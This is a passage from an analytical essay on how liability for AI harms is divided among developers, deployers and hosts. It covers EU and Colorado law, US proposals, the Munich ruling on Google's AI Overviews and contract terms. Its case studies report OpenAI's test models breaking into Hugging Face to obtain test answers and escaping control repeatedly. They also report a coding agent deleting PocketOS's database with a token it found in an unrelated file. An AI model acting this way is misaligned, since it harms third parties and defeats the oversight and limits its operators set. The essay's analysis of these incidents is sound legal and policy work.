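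The text of the Product Liability Directive supports them. It covers products that someone has put on the market or into service in the Union, and Article 11(1)(a) excuses a manufacturer that did neither. A developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test in California could probably use that defence. The EU's AI Act works through safety duties and fines, and the fines don't compensate victims, though Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, maintains that the Act deals adequately with the risks from autonomous agents.

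### Colorado divides by fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* explicitly divides liability between developers and deployers. It covers AI systems that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It doesn't create a new right to sue. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, the legislature removed a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination that was in an earlier version, but companies can still be liable under existing discrimination law.

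When someone brings such a claim, section 6-1-1707 requires the court to assign each developer and deployer its share of the fault. This follows the contribution principle but also takes blame into account. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank applicants, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000. If the court finds the developer 40 per cent at fault for a biased model and the employer 60 per cent at fault for ignoring warnings about it, the developer owes $40,000 and the employer owes $60,000. The section creates no new joint and several liability, so if the employer is bankrupt and no other law makes the developer cover the employer's share, the applicant loses $60,000.

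A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer rejected job applicants using a tool sold for planning shifts, only the employer would be liable. This rule is sensible when the developer couldn't have known about the misuse, but harder to defend when the developer expects customers to misuse the product and keeps collecting their fees.

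The section also voids any contract term that requires a deployer to cover damages resulting from the developer's own part in discrimination. The term stands if the developer gave the deployer the required documentation and the system was then used in a way the developer hadn't intended. Companies may still buy insurance, so a developer can spread the cost of its own fault across an insurer's other clients.

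### Washington prefers lawsuits to rules

In early autumn 2026, the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he held OpenAI's management responsible (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This is a contribution view that places responsibility mainly on the developer.

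*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays for the damage that rogue agents do, or on how careful developers have to be. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A victim could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done.

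Two proposals in Congress would settle part of this in different ways. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable for harm regardless of how careful they had been. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, notes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, as the baker needs to. If a careful developer's agent broke into a hospital's records, the developer would owe the hospital compensation under Trahan's draft but nothing under the senators' bill.

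In October the administration's AI task force warned that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Then, on 12 November, officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more of them (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The advice concerned action by regulators, so it needn't affect victims' lawsuits. It could help victims if the reports become public, because they would show what developers knew and when.

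### When one company is both developer and deployer

A Munich court could easily identify the right defendant in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, because Google both develops the AI and shows its answers to the public. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an overview had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. The court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026.

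According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overviews are Google's own content and Google is directly liable for false statements in them. It can't use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and to companies that host other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons:

- The overviews use their own words.
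- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- Treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims of such falsehoods with no legal remedy.

These reasons fit the contribution principle well. If no website made the claim, Google can't pass responsibility to one. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported. Checking might have protected a reader from being misled, but the publishers had no way to make readers check. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

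The ruling forbids Google from repeating the claims but doesn't order it to compensate anyone. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, which in Germany goes to the state. To recover lost sales, the publishers would have to prove the loss and normally also show that Google was at fault.

The case also leaves open what happens when the developer and the deployer are different companies. Suppose a travel site used a rented model to write hotel summaries, and one of them falsely accused a hotel of fraud. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the summary would probably count as the site's own content. Whether the site could then get its money back from the developer would depend largely on their contract.

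### What developers' contracts do

Anthropic and OpenAI have used fairly similar standard terms. The table lists the main ones as of 2025. Companies revise their terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most it owes a business customer | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Most it owes a consumer | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher | $100, or six months' payments if higher |
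| Claims it covers for business customers | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | Claims that authorised paid use, or its output, infringes intellectual property |
| Claims that business customers cover for it | Claims about their applications, their content or their misuse of the service | Claims about their inputs or their breach of its usage rules |

OpenAI's terms limited what each side could owe, but the limit didn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs. A small customer could therefore owe OpenAI far more than it had ever paid for the service.

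Suppose the developer in the flood case used terms like OpenAI's, and the software firm had paid it $10,000 over the previous year. If the baker won the full $60,000 from the software firm, the firm could recover at most $10,000 from the developer, although the developer's share by contribution was $22,500. If the baker won the $60,000 from the developer instead, the developer could ask the software firm for all of it, because the claim was about the software firm's application. The developer might not recover the full amount, because courts in many American states are reluctant to enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence unless the wording is very clear. But the developer could end up paying $10,000 or nothing, depending on whom the baker sued.

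Capping a developer's liability at the fees a customer has paid resembles Caney's and Bell's idea that an ignorant contributor should pay no more than it gained. But the cap counts the whole fee, including the part the developer spent on computing, so it can exceed the developer's profit from that customer. It also protects developers that could easily have known about the risk, unless their conduct falls under an exception such as gross negligence.

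Developers have been more generous about copyright. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued over material its AI had generated. This makes sense because customers can't inspect the training data, and they might not buy a service that could expose them to copyright lawsuits. The developer chose the data, so it can usually avoid that risk at the lowest cost. The standard terms contain no similar promise about property damage or injured patients.

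None of these terms bind the baker. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive also prevents contracts from limiting what a firm owes the victims the directive covers. The terms determine which firm bears the loss after the victim's claim, and they can put nearly all of it on a firm that would owe less than half under the rules of contribution.

### Who pays in the end

Who the law holds liable may matter less than it seems, because prices can adjust. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable. Liability then affects the price, but the parties take the same precautions either way.

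The agent in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $60,000 flood in a building, so the expected cost is $600 per building each year. The developer could fix the agent for $100. If the developer isn't liable, it charges $10,000 for a year's access.

| Who is liable, and whether the developer fixes the model | Yearly fee | Deployer's expected damages | Deployer's total cost |
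|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, no fix | $10,000 | $600 | $10,600 |
| Developer, no fix | $10,600 | $0 | $10,600 |
| Deployer, with fix | $10,100 | $0 | $10,100 |
| Developer, with fix | $10,100 | $0 | $10,100 |

The deployer bears the same cost whoever is liable, because a liable developer adds the expected damages to its fee. Either rule also leads the developer to make a fix that adds $100 to the model's price but prevents $600 in expected damages. A liable deployer will pay the extra $100, and a liable developer will make the fix to avoid the damages. A deployer that insists on an indemnity may therefore just be buying insurance from the developer.

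The result is different when a new law makes AI firms pay for losses that victims used to bear. For the industry, this works like a tax of $600 per building. In a competitive market, the part that customers pay is roughly

$$\text{share passed on} = \frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D}$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is how strongly supply responds to price (the percentage change in supply for a 1 per cent change in price) and $\varepsilon_D$ is the size of the same response in demand. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, customers pay $450 through higher prices and suppliers absorb $150. If the two respond equally, each side bears $300.

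Pass-through puts a rough version of the benefit principle into practice, though no legislature voted for it. The owner of the office block pays a little more for building services and perhaps raises the tenants' charges. Nobody has to trace their gains or send them a separate bill. But what people pay depends on the service's risk, so a tenant who gains very little may pay as much as one who gains a lot. Some services are also free to users, so there is no price to raise. Google can't charge searchers more for an AI Overview, so its shareholders or advertisers would have to bear the cost of errors, unless it showed fewer overviews.

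A single fee also charges careful and careless customers the same amount. Suppose half of the deployers are careful and each cause an average of $120 a year in damages, while the careless half each cause $1,080. A liable developer that can't tell them apart adds $600 to everyone's fee. The careful deployers pay $480 too much, and some may leave. If they all left, the developer would have to add $1,080 to the fee for those who remained. Audits or discounts for safe settings would help, but they cost money.

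### Where the bargaining argument fails

Coase's argument applies only when one of the firms has to pay the victim. If neither has to pay the baker, the developer skips the $100 fix, charges $10,000, and leaves the baker with an expected loss of $600 a year. The baker could in theory offer the developer $100 to make the fix, but the baker doesn't know that the agent exists, and no one can bargain with every company whose software might one day harm them.

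Liability fails in a different way when the liable firm has few assets. Suppose the deployer is the only party liable and has just $6,000. Its expected payment is 1 per cent of $6,000, or $60 a year, so it won't pay $100 for the fix. The two firms are better off agreeing to leave liability with the one that can't pay in full, and the baker bears most of the cost. Joint and several liability prevents this if the developer is also at fault, because the baker can then collect the remaining $54,000 from the developer. A rule that makes a manufacturer cover whatever its customers can't pay can also prevent it. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed such a rule in 2005.

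A developer with enough bargaining power to dictate its terms still has a reason to offer efficient ones, because customers will pay more for a service that leaves them with less risk. Its power then mostly determines who keeps the savings. This incentive weakens when small customers misjudge the risk. If the software firm thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a flood each year, it will pay only $30 for protection and turn down a $100 fix that would have prevented $600 of expected damage. Such mistakes are easy to make when standard terms run to thousands of words.

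### When customers can't see how good the model is

Even a careful, solvent customer may be unable to tell whether the developer has made the fix. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In the model, a professional such as a doctor, lawyer or architect decides whether to follow an AI system's advice, and a mistake harms someone else. The developer can privately spend money to make the system more reliable. The professional can pay to check an answer but may miss an error.

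Their illustration uses abstract units, treated here as $10,000 each. An architect can choose a safe design or a risky one that earns $40,000 more. There is a 30 per cent chance that the risky design is dangerous, in which case it does $200,000 of damage to a third party and $40,000 to the architect's reputation. The AI assesses whether the design is safe. When the AI is unreliable, its answer is no better than a coin toss. For $2,000, the architect can run a check that catches 80 per cent of unreliable answers.

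If the architect is liable, the architect checks whenever it is worth checking and uses the AI efficiently as it is. But the developer spends nothing on improving the AI, because it doesn't pay for mistakes and customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. The Coase argument fails here because the architect would buy a better model but can't verify that one is on offer.

If the developer is liable, it invests until the last bit of reliability costs as much as the damages it saves. When nobody checks the answers, that point is where

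$$\text{marginal cost of reliability} = \frac{qH}{2}$$

Here *q* is the chance that the risky design is dangerous and *H* is the damage. The formula divides by two because even an unreliable answer is right half the time. In the example, each percentage point of reliability is worth $300 to the developer. If the architect checked the answers, each point would be worth only $60, because the check would catch four-fifths of the mistakes anyway. Better human checking can therefore lead a developer to make a less reliable product.

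In the example, the architect's reputation is worth too little to make checking worthwhile when someone else pays the damages. The architect therefore builds whatever the AI approves. The formulas of De Chiara and colleagues give these results for an AI that starts out 50 per cent or 80 per cent reliable:

| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Final reliability | Developer's fee | Joint profit | Chance of harm |
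|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Architect | 50% | $11,200 | $11,200 | 1.5% |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | $22,900 | $9,900 | 5.5% |
| 80% | Architect | 80% | $20,400 | $20,400 | 0.6% |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | $26,500 | $21,900 | 1.6% |

Joint profit is what the two parties have left after damages, checking and investment. It is higher with the architect liable when the AI is weaker, because checking then matters more than improving the model, and higher with the developer liable when the AI is stronger. With these numbers, developer liability becomes the better rule once the AI's starting reliability exceeds about 65 per cent. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may shift from user liability to developer liability as the technology improves.

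The developer passes the cost of liability on through its fee. With the weaker AI, making the developer liable roughly doubles the fee, from $11,200 to $22,900. The $11,700 increase slightly exceeds the $11,000 the developer expects to pay in damages.

In the last column, harm to the third party is more than twice as likely when the developer is liable, even with the stronger AI, because nobody checks the answers. De Chiara and colleagues use joint profit to measure social welfare because they assume that damages fully compensate the victim. That assumption may be close to true for ovens, but it is false for a patient who dies after a wrong diagnosis. The case for keeping some liability with the person who can check the answers is stronger when money can't repair the harm.

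Making the developer liable can also discourage professionals with valuable reputations from using AI. A surgeon may know that she won't check the AI's answers if the developer pays for mistakes. Because a mistake would still ruin her reputation, she may prefer not to use the AI. If she were liable herself, she would use it and check its answers.

One compromise is to hold the professional liable if she didn't check the AI's answer and the developer liable if she did. This encourages her to check, sometimes too much, because she may check only to shift the liability. She would also have to prove in court that she had checked. And when the AI is so reliable that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops improving it. Splitting the damages between the two eases both incentive problems but solves neither, because each extra dollar the professional owes is a dollar the developer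 doesn't owe, which reduces the developer's incentive to invest.

The flood agent only partly fits this model, because it opened the valve without asking anyone. The nearest thing to a check was the night alarm, which the staff switched off. Still, the facilities company couldn't see how often the AI model mistook old readings for new ones, just as the architect can't see how often the AI guesses. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment if customers could see an AI model's true reliability and the user could pay. A trustworthy public test of how agents handle old readings would let a deployer pay more for a better model, giving a developer a reason to build one even if it owed the baker nothing.

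## Three AI supply chains put to the test

Public tests of AI agents could help deployers pick safer ones, but testing can also do damage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a hosting company that had no part in the test. Three months earlier, an AI coding agent had deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company that had chosen to use it. Applying the three principles leads to mostly the same answer about who should pay in the first case, but to very different answers in the second. A third case, about an open-weight model, is hypothetical.

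### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, looking for the answers to the test. The company had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such things, to measure the most they could do.

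Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The attacking models also got into four accounts on four other services, and the path between OpenAI and Hugging Face ran through several companies' products.

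| Party | Its part in the breach | What it gained from the test | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built the models, designed the test and ran it | Knowledge of what its models can do, and faster research than tighter controls would have allowed | Yes |
| JFrog | Made software that OpenAI used in the test environment and that had an unknown flaw | At most a fee for the software | Probably |
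| A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company | Left a service of its own unsecured | Nothing | Unknown |
| Modal Labs | Hosted that customer | At most its usual fee | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Ran systems with weaknesses that the models found | Nothing | It is the victim |

OpenAI both built and ran the models, so there is no need to divide the bill between a developer and a deployer. But the contribution principle could still give an awkward result. If the breach also needed the flaw in JFrog's software, the unsecured service and the weaknesses at Hugging Face, equal Shapley shares would charge OpenAI only a quarter of the loss and leave Hugging Face to bear another quarter.

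That is hard to accept. Hugging Face had a right to keep strangers out of its systems, regardless of how good its security was, and JFrog could not have fixed a flaw it didn't know about. The calculation is probably also factually wrong. Forlini reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and quotes Hugging Face's observation that AI agents can quickly replace failed paths with new ones. If the models had a nine in ten chance of getting in without the unsecured service, a calculation with only OpenAI and the Modal customer would cut the customer's share from half to a twentieth. A more persistent agent depends less on any single weakness, so more of the responsibility returns to whoever set it running.

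Other claims about OpenAI's conduct are still allegations. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

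The accounts also differ on who noticed the breach. OpenAI said in July that its own security team discovered the activity. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 July, after the attack had ended and Hugging Face had gone public. If Reuters is right, the cheapest precaution may have been reading the logs. Clem Delangue, who is not a neutral judge as chief executive of Hugging Face, called this "101 of agent monitoring".

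The contribution principle applies whether or not these allegations are true. OpenAI chose to run the test, and the test led the models into a stranger's computers, which is enough for outcome responsibility. The company can't easily plead ignorance, because the test asked the models to hack. At most, it can say that it expected its test environment to contain them. It may well have been right to run the test, since the public is safer if developers know what their models can do. But it can still owe compensation, just as the shipowner in *Vincent* had to pay for the damage to the dock despite being right to keep the ship tied up.

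OpenAI's gain is much harder to measure. The stolen answers were worth nothing to it because they spoiled the test. A better measure is how much OpenAI gained by running the test as it did instead of running a safer version. After the breach, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", so part of its earlier gain was the research time it had saved with looser controls. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much that time was worth.

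Subtracting costs could eliminate the gain. OpenAI told a security conference in August that its investigation had used 3 million hours of computing. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who valued this at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. Under a benefit principle that counts net gains, the money OpenAI spent finding out what its own agents had done would reduce what it owed the victim. That seems wrong, because OpenAI had to investigate anyway.

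Capacity is the simplest of the three principles to apply. OpenAI can afford to compensate Hugging Face, even though it is losing money. So OpenAI should pay under all three principles, which conflict mainly over how much it owes.

### What Hugging Face asked for

According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Delangue asked OpenAI in late July to release the agents' traces, the records of everything they had done, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. He did not threaten to sue. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when the article appeared.

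OpenAI offered other kinds of help, none of it in cash. It investigated the breach with Hugging Face, contributed to the published account, and gave the company access to a programme that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. It also promised to notify the owners of the other accounts. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and has since published technical and independent reports, though these are less than the full record that Delangue wanted.

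The $100 million request was mainly meant to protect people whom this breach didn't harm, rather than to compensate for losses. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million in staff time and repairs, an invented figure. Under the contribution principle, OpenAI would owe that $5 million, and the other $95 million would need a different justification.

The Next Web suggests that the amount depends on what went wrong. If an AI system escaped on its own, the whole field has a new problem and needs new tools. If an engineer misconfigured the test environment, one company made a mistake and "owes an apology rather than a fund".

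This gets the contribution principle almost backwards. A mistake by OpenAI would make its duty to Hugging Face clearer, and an apology doesn't replace staff time. If escaping agents are a problem for the whole field, a fund may well be justified, but every developer with similar agents should then pay into it. Anthropic had found three comparable incidents of its own by August. The case for charging OpenAI alone the full $100 million would have to rest largely on its capacity to pay. The Next Web notes that Delangue asked for payment in the currency OpenAI has most of.

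Delangue also said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent affects blame but not the duty to repair. Hugging Face can waive compensation for its own loss, or ask for something it values more, but it can't waive the claims of the Modal customer or the people whose accounts the models entered.

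### The lawsuits that followed

On 29 September 2026, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but seeks no damages. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. LASST argues that it has the right to sue because it diverted staff time and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

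The suit relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This closes the most obvious form of the responsibility gap. But barring that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI is liable or determine how several companies should divide the cost. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Anthropic still describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

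State governments acted at about the same time. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants a court to order changes, fine the company $2,500 per violation and make it give up its profits from the risky practices (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

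The demand for profits applies the benefit principle, and it largely avoids the objection about innocent gains, because the state would first have to prove that OpenAI broke the law. It may still raise little money, since an unreleased prototype earns no fees and the company as a whole runs at a loss. To find a substantial gain, the court would probably have to count what OpenAI saved by spending less on containment and monitoring.

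The fines could also be small. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, a twentieth of the lowest estimate for OpenAI's own investigation. Reaching $100 million would take 40,000 violations. A court might reach that number by counting misleading statements to customers instead of escapes, but then the fine would depend more on how many people OpenAI misled than on how much damage its agents did.

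The complaint also argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This argument is about prevention, as is most of the climate debate. An order to contain agents properly would make OpenAI bear that cost in future, but it wouldn't reimburse Hugging Face for what it has already spent.

### The database that an agent deleted

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. The main first-hand account of its accident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which its founder, Jer Crane, posted as lifeof_jer. He described how Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds. Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, stored both. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

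Anthropic was therefore the developer, Cursor the integrator and Railway the host. PocketOS was the deployer and the first victim, followed by its customers. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis in which rental businesses had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. Railway later helped recover data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

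Crane blamed systemic failures at two vendors. A summary of his account on bubbles.town suggests that each party had some part in the loss:

- The agent was doing a routine task that had nothing to do with live data, and tried to solve a problem by deleting a storage volume.
- It used an access token that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
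- Railway's system gave that token the power to delete live data, and did not ask for confirmation.
- Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the database, so they disappeared with it.

These are one side's claims, and the other companies might divide the blame differently. The agent's "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken, isn't reliable evidence of what happened inside it, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one. If the rules were in its instructions, the confession supports making Anthropic or Cursor pay for an agent that didn't follow them. It could also lead jurors to blame the agent itself, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

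In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) use the case to ask whether the AI company, the coding tool or the firm that gave the AI access should be liable. They leave out the host, Railway, although it may have had the cheapest fix, because one confirmation step would protect every customer whichever AI tool they used. They suggest borrowing an American doctrine that makes every party in a product's chain of distribution liable. For the coding agent, that chain would run from Anthropic through Cursor to PocketOS, but it would not include Railway, which sold PocketOS a separate service.

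India's consumer law, which Kumar and colleagues examine, covers faulty services and property damage but excludes commercial and economic loss. The EU's product liability rules have a similar gap.

### Does a victim who chose the tool deserve less?

Unlike the baker or Hugging Face, PocketOS was using the AI system that harmed it and expected to benefit from it. Suppose PocketOS lost $100,000. In the previous year, the agent had saved it $30,000 in programmers' time, and Anthropic had made a profit of $200 from its business, Cursor $300 and Railway $500. All these figures are invented. Suppose also that each of the four companies was responsible for a lapse without which the loss would not have happened.

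Under the contribution principle, each company is responsible for $25,000, so PocketOS recovers $75,000 from the other three and bears the rest. Under the capacity principle, Anthropic pays nearly everything because it is much richer than the others. Under the benefit principle, the three suppliers pay their combined profit of $1,000. PocketOS puts its $30,000 saving towards its own loss, and also bears the remaining $69,000 unless another principle covers it.

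A victim that would recover three-quarters of its loss if costs were shared according to contribution would recover 1 per cent if they were shared according to benefit, because customers often keep most of the gain from a useful product. The more useful the tool and the lower its price, the weaker the victim's claim.

Honoré's argument from reciprocity is a reason for everyone in the venture to share the loss, but it doesn't show that PocketOS, as the customer, should bear 99 per cent of it. PocketOS took the savings when nothing went wrong, but its suppliers also took their fees, and they had more control over the design.

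Suppose a second company used the same tools, made the same mistake with its access token and also lost $100,000, but had saved only $1,000 in programmers' time. It would be odd to compensate this company more generously because the agent had been less useful to it. A driver who gets a great deal of value from a car can claim just as much for faulty brakes as one who rarely drives, because the price of the car was supposed to cover working brakes as well as the benefit of driving it.

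PocketOS's own contribution to the loss, and any risk it knowingly accepted, should reduce its claim. Everyone who uses a coding agent knows that it sometimes writes bad code, so PocketOS could hardly expect compensation for an ordinary bug. But a user can know this without knowing that one mistake could delete the database and its backups together. If Railway clearly documented where it kept the backups, PocketOS's claim against Railway is weaker. If it didn't, PocketOS did not accept that risk just by choosing an AI tool.

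The victim's gain becomes relevant when it comes from refusing a precaution. Suppose Cursor offered a setting that asks a person to approve every deletion, and PocketOS turned it off to save $2,000 of staff time. PocketOS would then have risked its own data for a definite saving, and it would be fair for it to bear much more of its own loss. But the decision to turn off the protection justifies this more than the saving does, because the answer would be much the same if PocketOS had turned the setting off only because it annoyed the staff.

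None of this reduces what the car-rental businesses can claim, since they chose PocketOS and may never have heard of Claude. They would normally claim first from PocketOS, which made promises to them, and PocketOS would then seek repayment from its suppliers. If the suppliers' liability were capped at the previous year's fees, as in the developers' standard terms, PocketOS could be left paying for nearly all of its customers' losses as well as its own. A traveller who arrived to find no record of a booking had chosen only the rental firm.

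Anthropic had far more money to pay for the harm, but Railway was better placed to repair it by recovering the data. A host that restores a database may prevent more loss than it could afford to compensate. It seems fair to count that work towards Railway's share, since a company that expected no credit for it would have less reason to act quickly.

### An open-weight model on a rented server

An AI laboratory publishes an open-weight model for free. A firm with five employees fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, to write short crop-spraying plans. A farm contractor runs the modified model on a cloud company's computers. The original model usually warned users to check for nearby beehives, but the modified model stopped doing so because the fine-tuning examples were brief and contained no warnings. The contractor sprays a field while a neighbour's bees are out, killing 400 hives worth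 $120,000.

This invented case is a concrete version of the question Axios raises about agents built on open models. Suppose the loss would not have happened without both the small firm's fine-tuning and the contractor's failure to check for hives.

| Party | Gain from the system | Assets | Owes by contribution | Owes by benefit | Owes by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $0 | $500 million | $0 | $0 | About $1,200 |
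| Small firm | $4,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 | Less than $1 |
| Cloud company | $1,000 | $50 billion | $0 | $1,000 | About $118,800 |
| Contractor | $15,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | About $1 |

In this case the principles differ even on who should pay the most. Capacity assigns almost the whole cost to the cloud company, which rented out a computer and had no knowledge of beekeeping. The benefit principle leaves the beekeeper $100,000 short. Contribution identifies the right parties, but the small firm is $10,000 short of its $60,000 share. If the law made the firm and the contractor jointly and severally liable, the contractor would cover that shortfall and the beekeeper would recover the full loss.

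The cloud company's position would change if it did more than rent out a computer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to harm. Advertising the modified model for spraying would be such a choice. So would keeping it running after another beekeeper had reported dead hives, because the cloud company may be the only party that can quickly switch the model off for every customer who runs it there.

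Now suppose the original model was at fault because it misread the units on pesticide labels, and neither the small firm nor the contractor tested for this. If all three lapses were necessary for the harm, the laboratory owes $40,000. If it was excusably ignorant, Caney's and Bell's limit reduces its bill to zero because it earned nothing from the spraying, unless publishing the model brought it another benefit, such as a better reputation or sales of other services. Under Heyward's limit, which depends on means, it would pay the full $40,000.

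The laboratory also can't withdraw its model the way OpenAI withdrew its research prototype after the Hugging Face breach, when it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The laboratory can publish a corrected model and a warning, but the old copies will keep running on computers it doesn't know about. It knew when it published the model that it could never take it back, which is a reason to test more carefully before release. Because it accepted that risk, being unable to stop the harm now doesn't excuse it from owing anything.

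A better argument for sparing the laboratory is that it has no customers in this chain, so it cannot raise prices to cover the cost of liability. Liability would act as a tax on publishing models, and some laboratories would stop publishing them.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial models refused much of the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Z.ai presumably earned little or nothing from helping to contain a breach that OpenAI's models had caused.

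The EU's product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption makes sense for a university or a hobbyist, but less sense for a rich company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other products. A fair rule would probably make any laboratory that can afford it pay for defects that reasonable testing would have found before release. The laboratory would not pay for the missing bee warnings, because the small firm removed them.

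### One third of the original computing

The AI Act needs to distinguish between adapting a model and making a new one. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties such as documenting it, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

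The threshold applies only to outside modifiers, so a developer's own later training never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

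The Commission wrote this rule to assign regulatory duties, but it is one of the few official measures of how much someone has changed an AI model, so a court without better evidence might be tempted to use it to divide damages. Limiting a modifier's duties to its own changes fits the contribution principle well, but the threshold fits it badly.

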